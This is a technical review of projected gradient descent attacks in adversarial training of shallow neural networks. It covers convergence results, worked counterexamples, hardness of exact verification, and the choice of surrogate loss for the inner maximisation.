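# Convergence guarantees for projected gradient descent attacks in the adversarial training of shallow networks

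## Adversarial training and its inner maximisation

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberately harmful changes in its inputs. For each training input, it searches for the nearby input that harms the current classifier most, then updates the classifier on that input instead of the original. Researchers call the search the inner maximisation and the update of the weights the outer minimisation. They usually run the search with projected gradient descent (PGD), a short loop of gradient steps that is not guaranteed in general to reach the worst input. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) analysed the convergence of this loop for a network with one hidden layer in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, and knew of no earlier convergence analysis of it.

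Adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies, are easy to produce. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When a one-step attack shifted every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

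"Close" is usually defined by a ball around the input x. The attack may choose any perturbed input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ν, where ν is the budget. Experiments on images mostly bound the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). The convergence proofs for shallow networks use Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), which ‖·‖ denotes from here on. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a norm ball makes the attacker's power explicit, but that it is a threat model and not a full theory of what looks similar to people.

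### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one nested problem:

min over W of E [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ν of ℓ(W; x′, y) ]

Here W stands for the weights, (x, y) for an input and its label drawn from the data distribution, E for the average over that distribution, and ℓ for a loss that grows as the classifier does worse. The inner maximum is the largest loss over the allowed inputs when the weights are fixed. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss small on average.

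The formula is appealing because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the inner maximum at x is close to zero, no point in the ball can fool the classifier, including points that only future attacks would find. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. An attack that stops short of it returns a smaller value, so a small value from a poor attack does not rule out points that fool the classifier.

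### Network, margin and error

The proofs concern a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + a₂σ(w₂ · x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ · x)

Each hidden neuron r takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector w_r, which is row r of the matrix W, and applies an activation function σ. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a weight a_r and sums the results. A common activation is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). Leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(αz, z) with a slope α between 0 and 1, multiplies negative inputs by α, so the network is linear when α = 1.

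With labels y of +1 or −1, the sign of f(x) is the prediction, and the margin z = y f(x) measures how right the prediction is, with positive values for correct predictions and negative values for mistakes. Gradient methods can work on the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^−z), which is about 0.05 at z = 3, 0.69 at z = 0 and 3.05 at z = −3. Because the loss always falls as the margin rises, the best attack x*, which is the point of the ball with the highest loss, is also the point with the lowest margin.

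The clean error is the probability that the network misclassifies x. The robust error is the probability that it misclassifies at least one point in the ball around x, and it is at least as large as the clean error because x lies in its own ball. Margins depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling W in a ReLU or leaky ReLU network doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so comparisons between networks require the normalised margin, which is the margin after dividing W by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

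### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts at x, or at a random point of the ball, and repeats one update:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + η ∇ℓ(y f(x′ₜ)) )

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and η is the step size. The step goes uphill on the loss, which is the same as descent on the negative loss. The projection Π leaves points inside the ball unchanged and moves a point u outside it straight towards x until it reaches the surface, at x + ν(u − x)/‖u − x‖. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball, replaced the gradient by its sign, and took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST.

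For a linear network f(x) = v · x, the inner maximisation needs no iterative attack. The best attack is x* = x − yνv/‖v‖, which lowers the margin by exactly ν‖v‖. The problem is no longer this simple with one hidden layer. Gradient ascent is safe on a concave function because every local maximum is global. But each hidden neuron computes a convex function of the input, so neurons with positive output weights add convex pieces to f and neurons with negative output weights add concave ones. Their sum is in general neither convex nor concave, so the attack can't rely on concavity for either label.

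A network with two inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons already shows the damage. Let

f(x) = σ(x₂) − σ(x₁) − σ(−3x₁)

and take the input x = (0.1, 1) with label +1 and budget 0.5. The margin at x is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. PGD from x with step size 1 moves first to (0.389, 0.711), where the margin is 0.322. The second step leaves the ball, the projection brings the point back to (0.454, 0.646), and there PGD stays, however many more steps it takes. The margin at that point is 0.193, so the network looks robust at x. It isn't. The point (−0.374, 0.842) also lies at distance 0.5 from x, and its margin is −0.281 (−0.085 after normalisation).

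PGD missed the misclassified point because the third neuron outputs zero wherever x₁ is positive. At x that neuron contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradient doesn't reflect the steep drop on the other side of x₁ = 0. Random starts help because about 37% of the disc has x₁ < 0, and PGD reaches the misclassified point from any start there. The probability that ten uniform random starts all miss it is below 1%. But when the input has thousands of coordinates, the construction allows the corresponding region to be a tiny share of the ball.

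### What a hundred thousand restarts showed

Mądry and colleagues studied this problem experimentally. For individual test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they started PGD from 100,000 random points of the ball and ran each start until the loss levelled off. The end points were about as far apart as random points of the ball, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Yet the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss has many separate peaks, and the ones that PGD reaches have similar heights.

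They conjectured from this that no attack using only input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger loss may exist, since the restarts indicate only that gradient methods rarely find them. They also justified the weight update by Danskin's theorem, a classical result on differentiating a maximum, but noted that its conditions fail for their networks.

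Similar loss values across runs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because runs of one method can agree with each other without reaching the true maximum. The accuracy figures from the same work suggest that single runs can fall short. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty, so for nearly 3% of images a single run missed a mistake that further runs found. With 100 steps and twenty starts, accuracy was 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

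In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later attacked models including those of Mądry and colleagues, running 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum at each of seven fixed step sizes. These runs tended to level off at a lower loss than a variant with an adaptive step size reached, so PGD's plateau can't be assumed to be the maximum. Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had yet defeated.

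### Why the inner solution matters twice

The attack's output enters adversarial training in two places, and a poor output does different harm in each.

During training, the network learns from the perturbed inputs that the attack returns. If these are far from the worst ones, the gradient for the weights is not the gradient of the problem in the formula. Liang, Liang and colleagues warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that it can then move the weights in a misleading direction. In an extreme case, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack at a large budget learned to handle that attack's narrow set of outputs but showed no robustness to PGD.

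Researchers usually measure robust error after training by running an attack on test inputs and counting the mistakes. The attack may miss some mistakes, but every one it finds is real, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true robust error on those inputs. Croce and Hein ran a standardised set of attacks on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Liang and colleagues found, on samples of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, that the default iteration limit in this set of attacks often ends the search before the objective has reached its best value.

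If a laboratory used the same weak attack for both jobs, each harm could mask the other, which I think would be the worst outcome.

 In that case the network has learned to resist just the inputs on which the test relies, and the test raises no alarm.

### What a proof has to fix

A theorem that PGD comes close to x* must specify the loss that the attack tries to maximise, the network's activation and weights, and the properties of the data. The loss determines how strong the gradient is where the network is confidently right, which is where an attack usually starts. A smooth activation lets the proof use second derivatives, whereas ReLU and leaky ReLU divide the input space into regions on which f is exactly linear. Random weights allow averaging arguments over many neurons, but those arguments apply only before training moves the weights.

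Deng and colleagues used the squared loss, the smooth activation softplus, σ(z) = log(1 + e^z), and random weights, as at initialisation. They assumed only one thing about the data, that the prediction error stays between two positive bounds throughout the ball. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, used leaky ReLU with arbitrary hidden weights and a reflected version of the logistic loss for the attack. For their result on training as a whole, they also assumed that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin larger than the budget.

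*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* assumes an idealised attack that solves the inner problem optimally, and proves that adversarial training of shallow networks with early stopping can then reach the best possible robust error on general data. This assumption is legitimate for studying the outer minimisation, but the result does not show whether PGD can find optimal attacks.

Theory starts with shallow networks because there the gradient with respect to the input fits on one line:

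∇f(x) = a₁σ′(w₁ · x)w₁ + … + aₘσ′(wₘ · x)wₘ

For leaky ReLU, each σ′ is either α or 1, so moving the input changes the gradient only when some neuron's inner product changes sign, and a proof can bound how much each sign change affects the gradient. In a deeper network, later neurons take the outputs of earlier neurons as input, so the changes compound. Mądry and colleagues used only deeper networks in their experiments.

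Little is settled even for shallow networks. Mianjy and Arora's assumption on the data is so strong that a linear classifier would suffice, yet they knew of no earlier guarantee of robust learning for neural networks under it. Results on the outer problem are just as recent. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives what its authors believe is the first proof, for any non-linear network, that gradient descent on the weights approaches a robust margin only slowly.

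## Deciding what the attack should be shown to achieve

A theorem about PGD also has to fix what counts as success, because "PGD converges" covers quite different outcomes. From weak to strong, PGD may reach:

1. a stationary point, where one more step and projection leave the point where it is;
2. a local maximum of the loss, which no allowed point close by can beat;
3. a value near the global maximum, that is, a loss or margin within a stated error of the best attack's;
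4. a label flip whenever one exists, so that PGD returns a misclassified point for every input whose ball contains one.

Finding every flip and coming near the global maximum are overlapping goals, but neither implies the other. An attack that always comes within 0.1 of the lowest margin can still miss a flip if the best attack only gets the margin down to −0.05. An attack that stops at a margin of −0.01 has found a flip, even if the margin at x* is −3. Finding every flip comes last on the list because it allows no error. A test of robust error depends on finding every flip, while training depends more on the loss value the attack reaches.

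### Four outcomes on a line

One input is enough to separate the four. Let the label be +1, the input x = 0 and the budget 2, and give the hidden ReLU neurons biases:

f(t) = 1 − 0.9σ(t) + 1.5σ(t − 1) − 1.6σ(t − 1.5) − 0.5σ(−t) + 0.9σ(−t − 1)

The graph is a zigzag. It has peaks at t = 0 and t = 1.5, and PGD can stop at four places.

| Point | Margin | What PGD has achieved there |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1.0 | a stationary point, nothing more |
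| t = −1 | 0.5 | a local maximum of the loss |
| t = 1 | 0.1 | a local maximum within 0.2 of the lowest margin |
| t = 2 | −0.1 | the best attack, and the only one of the four that flips the label |

PGD started at t = 0 never moves, even though the margin falls on both sides. ReLU has no derivative at zero, and software usually sets the derivative there to 0, so the computed gradient vanishes. This stationary point has the highest margin in the interval, so a proof of stationarity alone does not show how harmful the attack is. Random starts with small steps do better. Half of them end near t = −1, three in eight end near t = 1, and one in eight reaches the misclassified point.

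### The linear benchmark

For a linear network f(x) = v · x with v ≠ 0, the four outcomes coincide at the closed-form attack, which lowers the margin by ν‖v‖. No allowed move lowers it further, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a flip is possible exactly when the margin at x is smaller than ν‖v‖.

For v = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5), label +1 and budget 0.5, the margin at x is 5 and ‖v‖ = 5, so the best attack moves x to (0.7, 0.1), where the margin is 2.5. PGD on the logistic loss with step size 1 reaches this point on its seventh step and stays there.

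The formula carries over to other norms. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, replace ‖v‖ with the dual of the attack's norm, which for an ℓ∞ attack is the sum of the absolute entries of v. In the example, an ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.5 lowers the margin by 3.5 instead of 2.5. Training then requires no inner maximisation, only minimising the average loss at the reduced margins, which is a convex problem in v.

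### Why no fast attack finds every flip

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and one output. Verification means confirming that no allowed input pushes the output past a threshold. A polynomial-time method for a coNP-hard problem would imply P = NP, which few researchers believe. Earlier hardness proofs required either many outputs or an unlimited number of layers. The 2024 result holds for any threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open set, so it covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of every size.

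In their proof, the network's output at the centre of the ball exactly equals the threshold, and the hidden neurons have biases. A slight variant of the proof, not in their paper, has neither feature and applies directly to the networks considered here.

Start from a graph with n vertices and a whole number, possibly negative, as the weight of each edge. A cut splits the vertices into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the edges between them. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether any cut has a positive value is NP-complete. Now give each vertex i an input coordinate pᵢ, add one more coordinate u, and let

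f(p, u) = δσ(u) − Σ wᵢⱼ [σ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + σ(pⱼ − pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the edges and the square bracket equals |pᵢ − pⱼ|. The input to attack has every pᵢ = 0 and u = 1, with label +1 and a budget ν below 1. Its margin is δ, which we set to ν/(2√n).

If some cut has a positive value, that value is at least 1, because the weights are whole numbers. Shifting each coordinate of one group of k vertices by ν/√k gives a total shift of length ν and makes the sum over the edges at least ν/√n, which equals 2δ. The margin is then negative, so the label flips.

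Suppose instead that no cut has a positive value. If we sort the coordinates of any point p by size, each gap between neighbouring values separates the vertices below it from those above it, and adds the width of the gap times the value of that cut to the sum. None of these terms is positive, so the margin stays at δu or higher, and u is positive everywhere in the ball. An attack that found every flip in polynomial time would therefore settle the cut problem in a single run, through the sign of the margin it returns.

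PGD can miss a successful attack even on a graph with three vertices. In this example, the weights are 2 between vertices 1 and 2, −1 between 1 and 3, and −3 between 2 and 3. Only the cut that isolates vertex 1 has a positive value, which is 1. With budget 0.5, the margin at the input is 0.144, and moving p₁ to 0.5 lowers it to −0.356. PGD started at the input misses this attack because every edge neuron is exactly at its kink and contributes no gradient. It lowers u to 0.5 instead and stops at a margin of 0.072. A random start would help here because there are only three cuts, but a graph with 100 vertices has about 6 × 10²⁹.

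### Settling for an approximate maximum

If finding every flip is too demanding a goal, a proof might aim for a value near the maximum, but the most general version of this is also hard. Approximating the largest output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network over a polyhedron, a region defined by linear inequalities, is NP-hard within any multiplicative factor. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) credit this result to a 2025 paper by Froese, Grillo and Skutella and add a bound on the running time.

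Their proof uses a box with equal sides, which is an ℓ∞ ball around its centre. It does not cover the ℓ2 ball, which is not a polyhedron, but the cut construction does. The construction's sum over the edges is zero at the centre of the ball, so its maximum over the ball is either zero or positive, and any multiplicative approximation of that maximum is enough to tell which.

"Within any factor" is a narrower claim than it sounds, because the difficulty in the hard cases is still in telling a positive maximum from one that is zero or negative. Allowing an additive error in the guarantee does not avoid this difficulty in general, as the construction behind the 2026 result shows.

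That construction starts from the problem of choosing one vertex from each of k groups in a graph so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The network has one input coordinate per group. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. Three hidden neurons per vertex build a narrow spike of height 1 at that vertex's number, and three per edge build a ridge of height 1 where two coordinates add up to the edge's sum. If such a choice of k vertices exists, their spikes and the ridges for the edges between them all peak at one input, where the output is k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the output is at least 1 lower than this everywhere.

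For k = 3, the maximum is 6 in one case and at most 5 in the other. Multiplying the output weights by 100 changes these values to 600 and at most 500, so a fast attack that always came within 50 of the maximum would distinguish the two cases. So no fixed additive error works for all networks, and a realistic guarantee has to let the error grow with the weights or state it in normalised margins.

Gradient steps are unlikely to make progress on the same network from a uniform random start. With three groups of ten vertices, the box in the proof has sides of length 27,000 and each spike is 0.25 wide. The start lies on a spike in all three coordinates with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³, and the gradient is zero away from the spikes and ridges.

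### What exact search costs

Exact search is possible, but the computation it needs can grow quickly with the input dimension. Each hidden neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional input space into at most on the order of nᵈ regions. The network is linear on each region, so an algorithm can list the regions, solve one easy problem in each and keep the best answer. With 100 neurons, there are at most 5,051 regions for two input dimensions, but up to about 2 × 10¹³ for ten.

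Froese and colleagues proved in the 2026 paper that this brute-force method is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula with three literals per clause has a satisfying assignment) takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, no algorithm running in time f(d)·Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾, for any function f, can decide whether a one-hidden-layer network has a positive output for some input, where N is the size of the network's description and d is the input dimension.

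This bound applies to the problem over the whole input space, even when all biases are zero. Scaling the input of a network with zero biases by a positive number doesn't change the output's sign, so restricting inputs to a ball centred at the origin doesn't change the problem. The same running-time bound holds for finding the approximate maximum over polyhedra.

### Whether noise on the weights removes the hard cases

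The constructions so far look fragile because their kinks meet at a single point and their spikes have exact positions. A little noise on the weights might destroy these hard instances. Noise has this effect in linear programming, which helps explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases.

Soltanalian (2026) argues in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that exact verification can stay hard even after small random changes to a network's parameters. In the theorem, an adversary picks a one-hidden-layer network with coefficients between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias before clipping and rounding. If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve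 every problem in NP. The inputs range over a box with sides of length 1, so the theorem applies to ℓ∞ attacks and leaves the question open for ℓ2 balls.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLU neurons per clause, plus one inactive neuron for a technical condition on precision. The network's largest output is exactly a third of the number of clauses that the best assignment satisfies. By a known theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied together from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. For m = 64, the largest output is therefore 21.3 for the first kind of formula and at most 19.2 for the second, and a threshold of 20.3 lies halfway between. The distance from the threshold and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise has a smaller constant, and the chance that it changes the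 right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

The theorem covers worst-case networks with a little noise added, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it can't be used to predict anything about trained ones. It also doesn't rule out results for weights drawn entirely at random, as at initialisation. This is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges relying substantially on language models to explore the proof and draft the text, so the result deserves an independent check before anyone builds on it.

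### Leaky ReLU, and what a theorem can leave out

Leaky ReLU offers no way round the hardness. With σ(z) = max(αz, z) and any slope α below 1,

ReLU(z) = [σ(z) + ασ(−z)] / (1 − α²)

The square bracket equals z − α²z for positive z and αz − αz = 0 for negative z. Two leaky neurons with opposite weight vectors can therefore replace each ReLU neuron, so every hard ReLU network becomes a leaky one with at most twice as many neurons. A proof that fixes the size of the output weights gains nothing either, because a positive factor can move from an output weight into the hidden weight vector without changing the function.

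The identity fails at α = 1 because the network is then linear, and the attack has its closed form. As α approaches 1, the new output weights grow. At α = 0.99 they are about 50 times as large as the old ones, so the bends that make the problem hard are small compared with the weights that produce them.

Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time guarantee must exclude some networks or some attacks. Fixing the number of inputs would be enough, since listing the regions then takes polynomial time, but images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Requiring y aᵣ ≥ 0 for every neuron instead makes the margin a convex function of the input, so PGD run on the margin with suitably shrinking steps approaches its lowest value. This requirement can't hold for both labels unless all the output weights are zero.

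A small budget also helps when the activation is smooth. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) study an iteration that treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to the best attack on that linear network, and repeats. PGD does the same in the limit of very large steps. Let G be the length of the output's gradient at x, and L a bound on how fast that gradient can change. If the budget ν is below G/(2L), the iteration converges to x*, and each step multiplies the error bound by νL/(G − νL). This factor is 1/3 when the budget is half the limit.

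Dvijotham and colleagues call their assumptions strong and say that the results do not immediately apply to most practical situations. ReLU and leaky ReLU violate these assumptions because their slopes jump, so no finite L exists.

Mianjy and Arora's theorem for leaky ReLU allows arbitrary hidden weights and budgets, but it does not cover flips whose normalised margin is only slightly negative.

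## Choosing the loss that the attack maximises

In most adversarial training, PGD maximises the same loss that the weight update then minimises. Two papers from 2023 argue that the attack should use a different loss. Mianjy and Arora use the reflected loss, −log(1 + e^z). *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) has the attack reduce the margin directly, separately against every wrong class. Their shared objection to the usual loss applies only to three or more classes. With two classes, the new loss still changes how fast PGD moves, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

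### The mismatch with the 0-1 loss

Adversarial training ultimately aims to reduce the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 for a correctly classified one. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training minimises a smooth surrogate that bounds it from above. This works for the outer minimisation, because if the upper bound is close to zero, the error must be too. But in the inner maximisation, a high upper bound does not prove that the input is misclassified. To guarantee an error, the attack must push a lower bound on the 0-1 loss above zero.

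Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible outputs of a network with K classes. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which reduces to the logistic loss when K = 2. Take K = 10. In the first output, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The prediction is right and the loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. If the attack can reach both outputs, maximising cross-entropy favours the first, even though it leaves the prediction correct.

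They add that the upper bound can be arbitrarily large without any misclassification, but this requires more and more classes. If the correct class has the highest probability among K classes, that probability is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. Any larger loss means that the prediction is wrong. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that the prediction is right, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. Between these two values, the prediction may be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and is empty for two.

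### Two classes have the same best attack

Like the logistic loss, the reflected loss falls strictly as the margin z rises, so the best attack x* maximises both. PGD can also get stuck at exactly the same points under either loss, because each loss's gradient with respect to the input is −y∇f(x′) times a positive factor, and the size of that factor doesn't affect whether a point is stationary. On the three-neuron network where PGD failed earlier, it gets stuck at the same point with the reflected loss.

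The factor is 1/(1 + e^z) for the logistic loss and 1/(1 + e^−z) for the reflected loss, and the two always add to 1.

| Margin z | Logistic loss | Its gradient factor | Reflected loss | Its gradient factor | 1 − log₂(1 + e^z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0067 | −5.007 | 0.9933 | −6.22 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.2689 | −1.313 | 0.7311 | −0.89 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.7311 | −0.313 | 0.2689 | 0.55 |
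| −5 | 5.007 | 0.9933 | −0.007 | 0.0067 | 0.99 |

An attack usually starts at a point the network classifies correctly, often with high confidence, where the gradient of the logistic loss is small. At margin 5 it is 148 times shorter than the gradient of the reflected loss. For the linear network with v = (3, 4), margin 5 and budget 0.5, PGD on the logistic loss needed seven steps to reach the best attack. PGD on the reflected loss needs one, because the first step has length 4.97 and the projection then brings it back to x*. Once the label has flipped, the reflected loss has the smaller gradient, and it shrinks as the margin falls. This doesn't matter if the attack only has to find misclassified points, but it slows an attack that should reach the lowest margin.

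The last column of the table concerns the lower-bound argument. The reflected loss is always negative, while the 0-1 loss is never below 0, so the reflected loss is a valid lower bound but cannot be used to prove an error. Rescaled to 1 − log₂(1 + e^z), it is positive exactly when the margin is negative, and it never exceeds 1. The logistic loss equals 0.69 at z = 0, so it must also be rescaled, through division by log 2, to be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The rescaling leaves the best attack unchanged and has the same effect on PGD as a larger step size.

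For two classes, the reasons to use the reflected loss are its gradient and the fact that it is concave in the margin, as Mianjy and Arora's convergence proof requires.

### An experiment with two digits

Mianjy and Arora measured the effect on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, which a linear classifier can almost separate. This dataset has 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU neurons for 20 epochs, once in the standard way and four times adversarially, and attacked each network with and without the reflected loss.

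They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats such steps. The other two are PGD with an ℓ∞ ball and PGD with an ℓ2 ball. The budget was 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2 in the ℓ2 norm. The error rates are averages over ten runs, and FGSM and BIM have one column each because reflection did not change their error rates to three decimal places.

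| Training | FGSM | BIM | PGD, ℓ∞ | Reflected PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Reflected PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.236 | 0.286 | 0.033 | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.256 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Reflected PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Reflected PGD, ℓ2 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

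On the standard network, ordinary ℓ2 PGD found mistakes on 0.3% of the test images (about six), while PGD with the reflected loss found them on 25.6% (about 540). Both losses have the same best attack, so ordinary PGD must have stopped far short of it.

Gradient size explains the gap. Mianjy and Arora's step size started at 10 and shrank to a fifth of its value after every ten steps. Suppose the network is linear, with margin 10 and a gradient of length 6, so a budget of 2 is enough to lower the margin to −2. On the logistic loss, PGD with this schedule only lowers the margin to about 9.8, however long it runs. On the reflected loss, the first step has length 60, and projecting it gives the best attack. Mianjy and Arora don't report their networks' margins, but networks that separate two such different digits are likely to have large ones.

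The FGSM and BIM columns support this explanation. Both methods use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which a positive factor doesn't change, so the two losses produce identical steps unless rounding turns a tiny gradient into zero. BIM on the ordinary loss found mistakes on 28.6% of the images, the same share as reflected PGD in the same ball, so using a fixed step length repaired the attack as well as changing the loss did.

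Small gradients are common outside this experiment too. The network in AI Village's practical tutorial *Gradient Attacks* had input gradients with lengths from 0.003 down to 0.000002, in an image space where two points typically lie at least 18 apart. The tutorial fixes this by dividing each gradient by its length. With two classes, this makes PGD on the logistic loss and PGD on the reflected loss the same algorithm, as does the sign step that Mądry and colleagues used. They presented PGD as a universal "first-order adversary", the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information, but given the 0.3%, this description can't hold for every version of PGD.

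The results for the adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret. Training with each reflected attack produced lower errors than training with its ordinary counterpart in every column. The difference was largest for ℓ2 training, where the error under reflected ℓ2 PGD was 0.8% with the reflected method and 3.4% with the ordinary one. But training with ordinary ℓ2 PGD, which found almost no adversarial examples on the standard network, had already reduced this error from 25.6% to 3.4%. Mianjy and Arora take this as a sign that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. A likely reason is that margins are small early in training, so the logistic gradient is still strong enough for the attack to be effective.

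Ordinary ℓ2 PGD was useless as a test because it produced nearly the same error on every network: 0.3% on the standard one and between 0.0% and 0.3% on the adversarially trained ones.

### Three classes separate the best attacks

With three classes, the choice of loss can change which attack is best. Mianjy and Arora show this with the identity network, whose scores are the coordinates of its input. The input is x = [3, 2, 1] and the first class is correct. To change the predicted label to the second class, an attack must close the gap of 1 between the first two scores, which takes a perturbation longer than 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The budget is 0.7078, so an attack can only just succeed.

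In one experiment, researchers evaluated every allowed perturbation on a grid of 800 × 800 × 800 points, with each coordinate limited to changes below 0.51, and sorted the points by loss. They counted how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 points flipped the label. Far more did so under a reflected version of cross-entropy than under cross-entropy, though still fewer than half.

The formula for the loss explains why cross-entropy does badly. With scores f₁, f₂ and f₃, it equals

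log(1 + e^(f₂ − f₁) + e^(f₃ − f₁))

so it also rises when the third class gains on the first, although a flip needs only one wrong class to overtake. The highest cross-entropy in the search region is 0.807, at scores of about (2.490, 2.475, 1.123), where the first class still leads by 0.015. The attack has spent part of its budget on raising the third score. Moving only the first two scores gives (2.4995, 2.5005, 1). This flips the label, but the cross-entropy there is 0.799. Even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would therefore report that the network is robust at x.

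Replacing cross-entropy takes some care, however. Mianjy and Arora describe the reflected attack as raising the log-likelihood of a wrong class, and taken literally, that objective fails on the same example. Within the attack budget, the second class is most probable at scores of about (2.519, 2.510, 0.904), where the first class still leads by 0.009 because part of the budget has gone into lowering the third score. The counts on the grid therefore probably come from a different form of the reflected loss, closer to the difference f₁ − f₂, which is lowest at the perturbation that flips the prediction.

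### Choosing which wrong class to attack

An attack that targets one wrong class at a time also has to choose the class. In their larger experiments, Mianjy and Arora chose the wrong class with the highest likelihood, but they also give a counterexample to this greedy rule. The input is x = [1, 0], the budget is 0.3, and the three class scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, or 2, 1 and 0 at x. The first class is correct, and the greedy rule picks the second. But the second score is always half of the first, so it can't overtake the first while x₁ is positive. The third class has the lowest score at x, but it is the only one that the attack can raise above the first. At [1, 0.3] its score is 3, and the first class's score is 2.

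Maximising ordinary cross-entropy succeeds on this example. The third class has a probability of only 9% at x, but its score changes so steeply that it dominates the gradient. A step of length 0.3 along that gradient raises the third score to 2.7 and lowers the first to 1.7. The greedy reflected attack can therefore be weaker than the attack it is meant to replace. Mianjy and Arora's convergence theorem covers two classes, and they list a principled extension to several classes as an open problem.

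Robey and colleagues avoid choosing a surrogate loss by attacking every wrong class. For each wrong class j, they define the negative margin M_j = f_j − f_y, where f_j and f_y are the scores of class j and the correct class y. If the largest M_j that any allowed input can reach is positive, that input is misclassified; if it is negative, no allowed input is misclassified. Maximising the negative margin over allowed inputs and wrong classes is therefore equivalent to maximising the 0-1 loss.

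Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), follows this directly. For each wrong class j, it starts a perturbed input at a random point and takes gradient steps that raise M_j, projecting after every step. It then returns the input with the largest negative margin. In training, the weight update still minimises cross-entropy on the returned input, since an upper bound is the right choice there. The attack and the update have different objectives, which is why the paper's title calls adversarial training a non-zero-sum game.

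BETA succeeds on the greedy counterexample. Within the budget, the second class stays at least 0.7 behind the first, but the third can get 1.06 ahead of it, so BETA returns the attack on the third. Robey and colleagues give another linear example, with scores of 1, 0 and 0 at the input and a budget of 0.8. The input with the highest cross-entropy within that budget is still classified correctly, by a margin of 0.2, but an attack on one wrong class puts that class ahead by 0.13.

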